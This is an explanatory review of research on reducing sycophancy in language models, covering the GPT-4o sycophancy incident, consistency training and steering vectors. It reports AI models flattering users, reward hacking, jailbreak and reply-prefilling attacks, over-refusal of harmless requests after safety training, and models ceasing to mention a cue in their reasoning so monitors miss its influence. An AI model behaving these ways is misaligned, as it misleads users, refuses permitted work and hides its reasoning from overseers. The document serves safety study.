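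Some of the seven models Wang and colleagues tested, such as Pythia and OPT, had never had this training. Those models still agreed with users, but this doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues also counted questions that a model couldn't answer. Older base models do little better than guessing on MMLU, so they would often have answered incorrectly even without the user's suggestion.

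### What companies changed, and what it cost

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that accidentally made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

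The release tests didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reactions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days after the release, started restoring the previous version the next day, and later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

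In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. In this test, one model acts out a long conversation with Claude and another grades the result. Anthropic also had the new models take over older conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic didn't select these conversations for bad answers, so some may not have needed correction.

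Haiku did best on this test because its training had emphasized pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this is why Opus did worse. The company describes the results as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

Anthropic's next attempt used training data about specific situations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used an automated grader to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice. The grader found it in 9% of all the conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

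Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations that included the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. During training, Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy graded them against Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't say how much the new data contributed. Because the grader checked for willingness to push back and hold a position, it is better at detecting too little disagreement than too much.

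Prompts can reduce sycophancy without training, but they can also overcorrect. In *SWAY*, a plain instruction not to be sycophantic left the behavior unchanged or made it worse. A prompt that had the models reason through how they would answer if the user had assumed something else brought most scores close to zero. A score of zero means the user's opinion has no effect. But Claude Haiku already leaned slightly against users' opinions, with a score of −0.08. The plain instruction moved it to −0.24, and the reasoning prompt moved it to −0.37.

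*FIGS* (2026) scored four newer models on both sycophancy and withholding validation the user deserved. A prompt that demanded strict factuality reduced sycophancy the most, but models then withheld deserved validation in 8% to 42% of cases. A more careful prompt lowered GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 8.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%, and the models almost never withheld deserved validation. The researchers tuned that prompt by hand on the same criteria they used for scoring, so it may work less well elsewhere.

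## Training a model to ignore a misleading cue

To find out whether a user's mistaken opinion changed a model's reply, one has to ask the same question without the opinion and compare the replies. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that the answer changes with something that shouldn't affect it. Ordinary training can miss such failures because it scores one answer at a time, so the researchers want developers to score related answers together.

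Consistency training uses pairs of prompts to teach a model to ignore a misleading cue. The clean prompt contains only the question, and the wrapped prompt adds the cue, such as a wrong suggestion. The model learns to respond to the wrapped prompt as it already does to the clean one, so nobody has to write the correct answer.

### One pair, step by step

The variants share one general loss:

loss = average over pairs of d(f(wrapped prompt, current weights), f(clean prompt, original weights))

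Here f is whatever should stay the same, such as the output text, and d measures how much f differs between the two sides. The clean side stays fixed because training could otherwise make the two sides agree by degrading the clean answer.

A model is asked "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Canberra (B) Sydney", and a wrapped version of the prompt begins with the misleading cue "I'm fairly sure it's B." We use invented probabilities, with the model answering A 90% of the time without the cue and 30% of the time with it. The developer samples an answer to the clean prompt, probably A, and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. If it is A, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and training pushes the logit of A up by 0.7 and the logit of B down by 0.7. If one step changed the logits by exactly these amounts, the probability of A would rise from 30% to about 63%. But one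 time in ten the clean answer would be B, and training on it would reinforce the mistake.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this version, known as BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on responses it had given without a cue, paired with prompts that suggested a randomly chosen answer. Before training, suggesting a particular wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. Afterwards the effect was 3 points, even on kinds of questions that the training data didn't include. A control model, trained on its own answers to prompts without cues, still showed an effect of 16 points.

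The training also reduced the average effect of eight other biases from 43 to 27 points. It had almost no effect on one of them, in which swapping the order of two options changes the model's choice. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to ignore.

### Matching text, activations or attention

Instead of the text, developers can match what the network computes on the way to it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first tried copying activations from a clean prompt into the run on the wrapped one. With activations copied at every layer, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying at a single layer achieved only 65%. They then trained models to produce the clean activations themselves, a method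 they call activation consistency training (ACT):

loss = average over layers and shared positions of ‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖²

Here h is the residual stream. The wrapped prompt is longer, so the loss covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. These include the whole question if the cue comes first, but little more than the tokens that close the prompt if it comes last.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two more methods. MLPCT matches activations inside the feed-forward networks, using cosine similarity. AttCT matches attention patterns, meaning how each attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens.

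### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained some models against sycophancy and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to prevent a refusal. The table shows their results for two of the five models. The last column averages results from two test sets of harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Model | Training | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Jailbreaks succeed (ClearHarm test) | Answers harmless requests |
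|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 68% | 76% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 80% | 11% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86% | 68% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 87% | 52% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89% | 3% | 76% |

BCT and ACT were within three percentage points of each other on sycophancy in all five models. BCT reduced jailbreaks far more than ACT did, but it also made Gemini refuse many harmless requests. Some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains and caused fewer of these refusals. ACT hardly changed how often the Gemma models answered harmless requests. The drop in Gemini could be chance, since the two sets together contain only 191 prompts.

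DPO can use the same pairs, with the clean response as the preferred answer and the wrapped one as the rejected answer. This method worked best against sycophancy in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but it made Gemini more sycophantic. The source of the target answers also matters. When Irpan and colleagues used old answers from GPT-3.5 as targets, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 66%.

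Even a model's own answers may be a poor target if they stay fixed throughout training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports that models trained on fixed answers with BCT memorize surface wording and do poorly on tests that adapt to them. The paper proposes training on responses that the model generates as it learns.

### Six problems, four methods

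Gautam and colleagues applied consistency training to six problems. The table covers five of them, and lower is better in every row. A dash means that they didn't test the method on its own or that the paper gives conflicting figures for it.

| Problem and measure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: share of the cues' original effect that remains | 100% | 78% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
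| Jailbreaks: success rate on ClearHarm | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
| Harmful persona: model adopts it | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Attacker starts the reply: added compliance, Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0% | 50% | – | 46% |
| Repeated rejection: high distress at turn 20, open-ended requests | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |

The three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect of sycophancy cues, while BCT barely helped. This conflicts with the earlier finding that BCT and ACT do equally well, even though the two studies share two models. Irpan and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method separately, so BCT may have had a worse learning rate in the later study. The internal methods did much worse on a different sycophancy test, where 50% agreement would mean no sycophancy. The models agreed with users 90% of the time before training and 80% to 84% of the time afterwards.

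AttCT reduced jailbreaks on average, but in Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything, it raised the success rate from 6% to 27%.

In the persona problem, the prompt lists individually harmless facts about a villain, and the model takes on that person's identity. BCT stopped this for all 44 people tested, although the training prompts described only one of them. MLPCT did too, but it made the model's answers worse when the facts described admirable people.

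The internal methods can't train a model to resist an attacker who writes the first words of its reply. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so those words can't change the activations over the prompt, and the loss is zero from the start. BCT compares what the model writes after those words, which is where the attack takes effect. Gautam and colleagues also mixed in some training on refusals, which may have contributed to BCT's perfect score.

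For the rejection problem, a simulated user rejected every answer from Gemma-3-27B for 20 turns, and another model rated how distressed the replies sounded. BCT reduced the rate of high distress at the last turn to zero on both open-ended requests and math puzzles. The internal methods made distress worse on the open-ended requests. On the puzzles, all three internal methods raised the last-turn rate according to the paper's text, but its table shows ACT slightly below the untrained model, at 86.7% compared with 89.3%. ACT's average distress score over all turns did rise, from 4.5 to 5.3 out of 10.

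Gautam and colleagues offer two reasons for the failure. The clean prompt contains only the question, so most of the roughly 600 tokens that the internal methods compare have no counterpart in it. These methods are also designed to match the activations in full, while distress may depend on only a small part of them. BCT avoids both problems because its target is a calm answer. The explanation is plausible, but ordinary instruction tuning also raised distress on open-ended requests, from 62% to 78%, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general.

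The sixth problem is that, after inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training can still trigger the bad behavior. Gautam and colleagues tested only BCT on this problem. They trained each inoculated model to respond with the instruction as it had responded without it, using fewer than 200 of the model's own responses. On one dataset, the instruction had triggered misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the model, and after BCT it almost never did.

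### How similar the methods are inside the network

Gautam and colleagues measured how each method shifted Gemma-3-4B's activations on sycophancy questions. In a middle layer, the shifts from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79. BCT's shift was nearly unrelated to theirs in that layer and pointed partly the opposite way in a deeper one. Copying one activation from the ACT model into the untrained model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions that training had corrected. The researchers conclude that these three methods share one pathway through the residual stream, and that BCT uses the same stream but a different direction.

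In this model, however, BCT hardly reduced sycophancy, with the cues' effect falling only from 43.6 to 41.8 percentage points. BCT's direction may differ because the training achieved little, rather than because output matching solves the problem in another way.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a fourth method, rate matching, then examined a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting those heads to the values they have when the cue is absent corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. All four methods had weakened the cue's effect, but it still reached the answer through those heads, much as DPO leaves toxic neurons in place.

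### When the cue is right

Consistency training assumes that the cue is irrelevant, but users are sometimes right. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 40% and options B, C and D 20% each. A user who is right 70% of the time, and whose wrong guesses fall evenly on the other three options, says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B is now

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

The model should switch to B, but consistency training teaches it to stay with A.

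Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong without a cue, suggesting either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount. The drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the four methods.

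Better training targets didn't solve the problem. In one version of BCT, the researchers used the true answers to correct the model's targets when the cue was right and to discard wrong targets when the cue was wrong. This preserved more of the model's reliance on correct suggestions, but it also made the model less resistant to wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach from another group, which trained models on cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the cue was right. Those models still did well when the cue was right.

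The training's effect also depended on the cue's position in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues had always put the cue before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT prevented less than a tenth of the cases in which a wrong cue had swayed the model. Varying the position during BCT made the training work for cues at the end too, but in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning. Position also mattered when Gautam and colleagues took the model they had trained with BCT against frustration and tested it on the persona problem. Its answers were better aligned than the untrained model's when the facts came before the question (62.5 compared with 52.6 out of 100), but much less aligned when the facts came after it (48.0 compared with 77.8).

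### When the clean answer is bad

The method also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Irpan and colleagues made sure of this for jailbreaks by keeping only requests that the model refused in their clean form. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when a model already misbehaves. They fine-tuned open models until each showed a particular failure, then applied several kinds of consistency training.

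| Failure | Change with ACT (percentage points) | Change with BCT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehavior learned from narrow bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT lowered sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT lowered it in 7 of 20, which could be chance. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the clean responses often contained the behavior training was meant to remove. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no claim to agree with, though the responses could still have contained unearned praise. In a comparison of base and assistant versions of Llama, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base models and hardly changed it in the assistant versions.

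They propose that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviors, which change when the prompt or the sampling changes, and reinforces stable ones. In their experiments, sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. If they are right, developers need to know how stable a behavior is as well as whether it depends on the prompt. But training models on their own answers, with no consistency requirement, also reduced reward hacking somewhat, so brittleness can't be the whole explanation.

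### Matching rates instead of whole responses

BCT trains a model to copy everything about the clean response, including the fact that it doesn't mention the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that this can hide the cue's influence. When a cue still changed the answer, models mentioned it in their reasoning much less often after BCT than before. Anyone checking the reasoning for undue influence would then be more likely to miss it.

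Their alternative, rate matching (RMCT), compares only how often a chosen behavior occurs. The model answers each prompt many times, and reinforcement learning gives each answer to the wrapped prompt the reward

reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is the rate of the behavior with the cue, p_ref is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the user's option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that picks this option gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Once the rates are equal, every reward is zero, so training stops short of teaching the model always to reject the user's choice.

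Imran and colleagues used RMCT and BCT to train Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore arguments for wrong answers. RMCT reduced the effect of this cue less than BCT did, but on other cues it did as well as BCT in Llama and better in GPT-OSS. RMCT also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cues, although GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often. RMCT needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 examples for BCT, but it sampled 256 answers to each question.

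Because RMCT compares rates, the prompts don't have to match token by token, and none of them has to be free of the cue. A developer could write the same request in the voices of people with different political views and pull the rates toward their average. This would help when the cue runs through the user's writing style and can't be removed. However, the experiments all used pairs of prompts with a removable cue.

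The reward also doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue after RMCT training. A model that favors D follows fewer suggestions of A, B or C, which explained much of RMCT's apparent advantage over BCT on cues Gemma hadn't seen in training. In Llama, RMCT still clearly outperformed BCT after the researchers allowed for such preferences.

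## Can one predict which behaviors steering will change?

Most ways of suppressing a behavior require a training run, so researchers rarely compare more than a handful of behaviors at once. Steering needs only a vector computed from a few hundred examples, and researchers have applied the same method, with the same settings, to dozens of behaviors in one model. If some feature of a behavior predicts whether an intervention will change it, these experiments are the most likely to reveal it.

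### How to compute and apply a steering vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from questions with two possible answers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. If the behavior is impatience, taking the 10 dollars is the matching answer. The developer runs the model on the question twice, once with each answer letter added at the end, and records the residual stream at that letter. Subtracting one recording from the other gives an activation difference, and the steering vector s is the average difference over N training questions:

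s = (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ, where Δᵢ = h(question i, matching answer) − h(question i, other answer)

While the model answers new questions, the program adds λs to the residual stream at the same layer, with a negative λ to suppress the behavior. To check the effect, researchers compare the logits of the two answers:

effect = (matching logit − other logit, with steering) − (matching logit − other logit, without steering)

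If the two answers were equally likely before steering, an effect of +1 raises the matching answer's probability from 50% to 73%. A negative effect means steering with a positive λ made the behavior less likely.

### Behaviors that hardly respond, and questions where the effect reverses

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages for a few behaviors. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions in 40 datasets on topics including personality, sycophancy, truthfulness and risky goals. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of the line relating λ to the difference between the two logits.

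Steering changed some behaviors a lot and many hardly at all. Its effect varied widely between questions within every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

The answer format caused some of this. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B to the answers so that the vector wouldn't favor one letter. Steering still worked better in one dataset when the matching answer was B, and in another when it was A, so balancing the letters in the training data can't fix this.

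The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models tested, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. This gives some hope of predicting from the behavior whether steering will work. But the format and wording of the datasets, rather than the behaviors, could explain why the results were similar in both models.

The vectors often still worked when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt. They worked better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a drawback, because developers need steering most when a model doesn't already behave as they want.

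### Agreement among the training examples

Braun tried to explain the differences between 36 such datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. His first predictor was how well the activation differences agree with the steering vector:

agreement = average over i of cos(Δᵢ, s)

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and two training questions gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. For another behavior, the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and the similarity is 0.45. All four differences are equally long, but the second two mostly cancel each other out, so their average is shorter and less similar to each of them.

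When all the differences have the same length, the agreement is the length of the steering vector s divided by that length. In the most steerable datasets, the average difference was about twice as long as s, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, which corresponds to an agreement of less than 0.25.

The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected every recorded activation onto a line in this direction and computed

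d′ = |mean of matching − mean of other| / √(average of the two variances)

If both groups are bell-shaped and equally spread out, a cutoff halfway between their means misclassifies about 2% of the activations when d′ is 4 and about 31% when d′ is 1.

Both measures correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of test questions on which the effect reversed. That share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. More training data would hardly have helped, because in most datasets a vector computed from 150 questions pointed in almost the same direction as one computed from 500.

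Changing the training prompts didn't help either. Braun tried seven kinds, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior and some with worked examples. The resulting vectors sometimes differed greatly, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was clearly best. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, also reports that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the prompt.

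Instructions and worked examples made the activation differences agree much more, but steering became no more reliable, so high agreement isn't enough to make steering work. This is probably because adding similar instructions to all the positive examples gives their activations something in common that may have little to do with the behavior. Agreement is informative when comparing datasets with the same prompt format, but a developer can't improve a vector just by increasing agreement.

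Both predictors also need activations from the model. The structural hypothesis would require predicting steerability from a description of the behavior, which Braun describes as a long-term aspiration.

### Readability through the model's output layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a different predictor. It relies on the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into logits with the model's own output layer. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which the top token is then the correct answer:

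A(layer) = number of prompts where the top token at that layer is correct / number of prompts

He compared the highest value across all layers with the largest increase in a target word's probability that steering achieved. To make the comparison fair, he wrote 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, similar templates and groups of about equal size. The table shows six of these sets for Gemma-2-2B.

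| Possible answers | Highest readability | Largest gain in the target word's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 19.8 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 16.7 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 14.6 |
| positive / negative | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.00 | 0.1 |

Across up to 24 of these sets, the rank correlation between readability and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is a floor effect, since steering has almost no effect when readability is near zero. Among sets with readability above 0.1, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in three models, but only about 0.5 in the other two.

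The explanation is that the output step is approximately linear. If C stands for this step and d for the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering therefore raises the probability of "Asia" if C(d) gives "Asia" a high logit. The even/odd vector fails this test because it gives more than 13,000 tokens a higher logit than it gives "odd".

A linear probe's accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. Billa trained probes that were more than 93% accurate at every layer. But for prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.4 points, compared with 35 points at the best layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of examples, whether or not the model uses it. Steering along a probe direction did reduce toxic language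 in GPT-2, but the probe's accuracy alone didn't guarantee that it would.

The strong correlation disappeared when Billa compared tasks that hadn't been matched in this way. Across tasks such as arithmetic, geography and analogies, which have different prompts and different numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.54). The behaviors that developers want to suppress differ from one another even more than these tasks do.

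The measure also needs a target token. For insults one could use a list of swearwords, but uneven formatting has no such token, and for sycophancy the right token depends on the user's claim. Billa suggests adding up the probabilities of all tokens that fit a concept, or comparing whole probability distributions instead of measuring accuracy, but he tested the predictor across concepts only on single-token answers. The best predictor so far is therefore also the most closely tied to properties that particular words carry.

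### Fifty behaviors without a correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 much more varied behaviors, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. Contrary to their expectation, they found no sign that steering worked better when the positive and negative examples were further apart (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756).

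This seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies measured different things.

| Study | Predictor | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Agreement of differences; separation relative to spread | Change in the logits of two answers | Significant for both |
| Billa | Readability through the output layer | Change in one word's probability | 0.86 to 0.91 (matched), 0.18 (unmatched) |
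| Bas and Novak | Separation, not adjusted for spread | Rating of a whole answer | −0.045 |

Bas and Novak describe their predictor in one passage as the average difference between the activations of positive and negative examples, and in another as the difference between the ratings of the two sets of example texts. The second version measures how well the example prompts brought out the behavior and contains no information about activations.

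The first version is essentially the length of the steering vector, which matters little if one can choose the coefficient freely, because doubling the coefficient makes up for halving the length. In Braun's data, a short vector was a sign that the activation differences disagreed with one another, so length might still have been somewhat informative. But Bas and Novak created their examples with prompts that ask for the behavior or its opposite, and Braun's activation differences agreed much more when the prompts were of that kind. That may have left little variation to predict from.

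The measures of success differ too. The rating of a finished answer depends on how strongly the vector affects hundreds of tokens in a row and on the behavior's rating without steering. Finally, Billa's result for unmatched tasks shows that even a good predictor can fail when the behaviors have little in common. Nobody has tested Braun's measures on the 50 behaviors, so we don't know whether they would have worked there.

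### Which kinds of behavior responded

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that simply tells the model whom to imitate or how to behave. These are the average ratings for four of their five categories:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
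| Types of people, such as pirates or vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can change a disposition but can't supply knowledge. One would expect this of a fixed vector, because it adds the same numbers at every token, while a convincing portrayal of Marie Curie has to mention particular facts at particular points. For the same reason, steering toward "personal data" would be unlikely to produce one person's real address unless the prompt already pointed to it.

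The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. In an experiment that varied steering strength, types of people and formatting reached the highest ratings, while personality traits peaked lower, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the table. Assistants are also usually agreeable and conscientious without steering, so some of the high ratings for personality may have little to do with it.

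The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could make the model use double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at making it write in capital letters. Both are diffuse properties that a simple program could check, so the structural classification would not have predicted the difference.

Steering also made the answers worse. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and roughly 80 with prompting. The steering averages may include poorly chosen strengths, because the researchers tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and coherence fell steadily as the coefficient rose. The behavior became stronger at first, then weakened as the text became incoherent.

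Newer methods still have this problem. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on up to 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written for each concept also caused more side effects. In general, the stronger the intended effect, the stronger the side effects.

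### Producing a behavior is not the same as suppressing it

Bas and Novak made a model more deceptive or more neurotic, while developers usually want to reduce these traits. A vector that can produce a behavior won't necessarily remove it. A vector can produce deception by activating just one of the ways a model comes to deceive, but to suppress deception it has to block most of them and leave a good answer in place of the bad one.

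Steering a model toward a behavior can have very different effects from steering it away. Removing a model's refusal direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly found that sycophantic agreement was much easier to produce than to remove.

Suppression has worked better when the steering depends on the prompt. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, used separate directions against made-up claims and against giving in to the user:

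h′ = h + a₁g₁(x)d₁ + a₂g₂(x)d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two directions, and a₁ and a₂ set their strength. The detectors g₁ and g₂ take the conversation x as input and return a number between 0 and 1. If the user neither makes a false claim nor applies pressure, both detectors should return 0, which leaves the model's activations unchanged.

In the tests, a user kept insisting on something that the patient's record contradicted. Without steering, a medical model with 4 billion weights eventually gave in during 570 of 600 such conversations. With steering, it held out longer in 551 of those 570. Although holding out longer doesn't mean never giving in, this is a large effect on a context-dependent behavior. The detectors probably explain much of it, because they supply the information about the prompt that a fixed vector lacks.

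### One vector for many kinds of error

A model can hallucinate, or state something false or unsupported, because it has learned a popular myth, confused two people or made a mistake in reasoning. One direction is unlikely to correct all of these. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, therefore assemble a new vector for every question. They sort the activation differences from their training examples into clusters and use the center of each cluster as a building block:

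v(h) = Σⱼ αⱼ(h)cⱼ + r(h)

Here cⱼ is the center of cluster j, the weights αⱼ depend on the activations h for the current question, and r is a small learned correction. A separate check determines whether to steer.

They also tested a version with the same check but a single fixed vector. The table compares the two on Qwen2.5-7B. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ReNeLLM rewrites harmful requests to avoid a refusal.

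| Steering | True answers on TruthfulQA | ReNeLLM attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 4% |
| One fixed vector | 50.9% | 88% |
| A new vector for each question | 54.3% | 97% |

The fixed vector achieved 90% of the question-specific vectors' improvement on refusal, but only 42% on truthfulness. This is one of the few comparisons that change only the behavior and keep the model and method the same, although the gap in truthfulness is just 3.4 percentage points and comes from a single model.

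BiPO, which learns one fixed vector by preference training, showed the same pattern. It blocked 99.7% of attacks on the same model but lowered truthfulness slightly, to 47.9%. The BiPO model complied with only 7.2% of the harmless requests in another test, though, so it had mostly learned to refuse. A model can give the same reply to every harmful request, but it needs a different answer for each factual question. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to the varied causes of hallucination, but the variety of answers needed may matter just as much.

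### Side effects on other behaviors

A vector can also change behaviors that nobody meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three main models. They steered against refusal, hallucination and social bias in turn, and each time measured what happened to everything else. For the intended behavior, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

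effectiveness = average of (score with steering − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 80% to 90% therefore counts as 50%. They measured side effects as the square root of the average squared change in all the other scores, so that increases and decreases can't cancel out.

Refusal was the easiest to change. In two of the models, the two best methods achieved more than half of the possible effect. Both of these remove a direction instead of adding a fixed vector. In the simpler one,

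h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w has length 1, so that nothing remains of the activations along w. Effectiveness against bias stayed below 20%, perhaps because the models already scored well. Against factual hallucination, steering had practically no effect in Gemma and Qwen but a large one in Llama. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal has a sharp boundary that one direction can capture, while hallucination isn't a single axis, though they stress that their data can't confirm this.

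The side effects depended more on which behavior was measured than on which one was the steering target. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, regardless of the target. Social behaviors such as sycophancy, and judgments about morality and politics, changed by more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other models. Removing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, which would be hard to predict from any description of hallucination.

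Steering refusal only when a prompt resembled the training examples reduced side effects without making the steering less effective. The same method worked poorly for bias because it couldn't distinguish questions that reveal bias from ordinary questions, which look much like them.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that the side effects of preventative steering can be larger than the intended effect. In preventative steering, developers fine-tune a model on data that teaches a bad trait while adding the vector for that trait to the model's activations, then remove the vector after training. The vector serves the same purpose as the instruction in inoculation prompting.

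The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or sycophancy. The table compares training without the vector to training with its strongest version. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model complied with, and the last column shows how much of the trait remained. Without the vector, trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

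| Trait and model | Attack success without the vector | Attack success with the vector | Trait score with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

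The hallucination vector hardly prevented hallucination in Llama, but it cut the success of attacks by almost two thirds. The sycophancy vector was far more effective against sycophancy in Llama but had little effect on attacks in any of the models.

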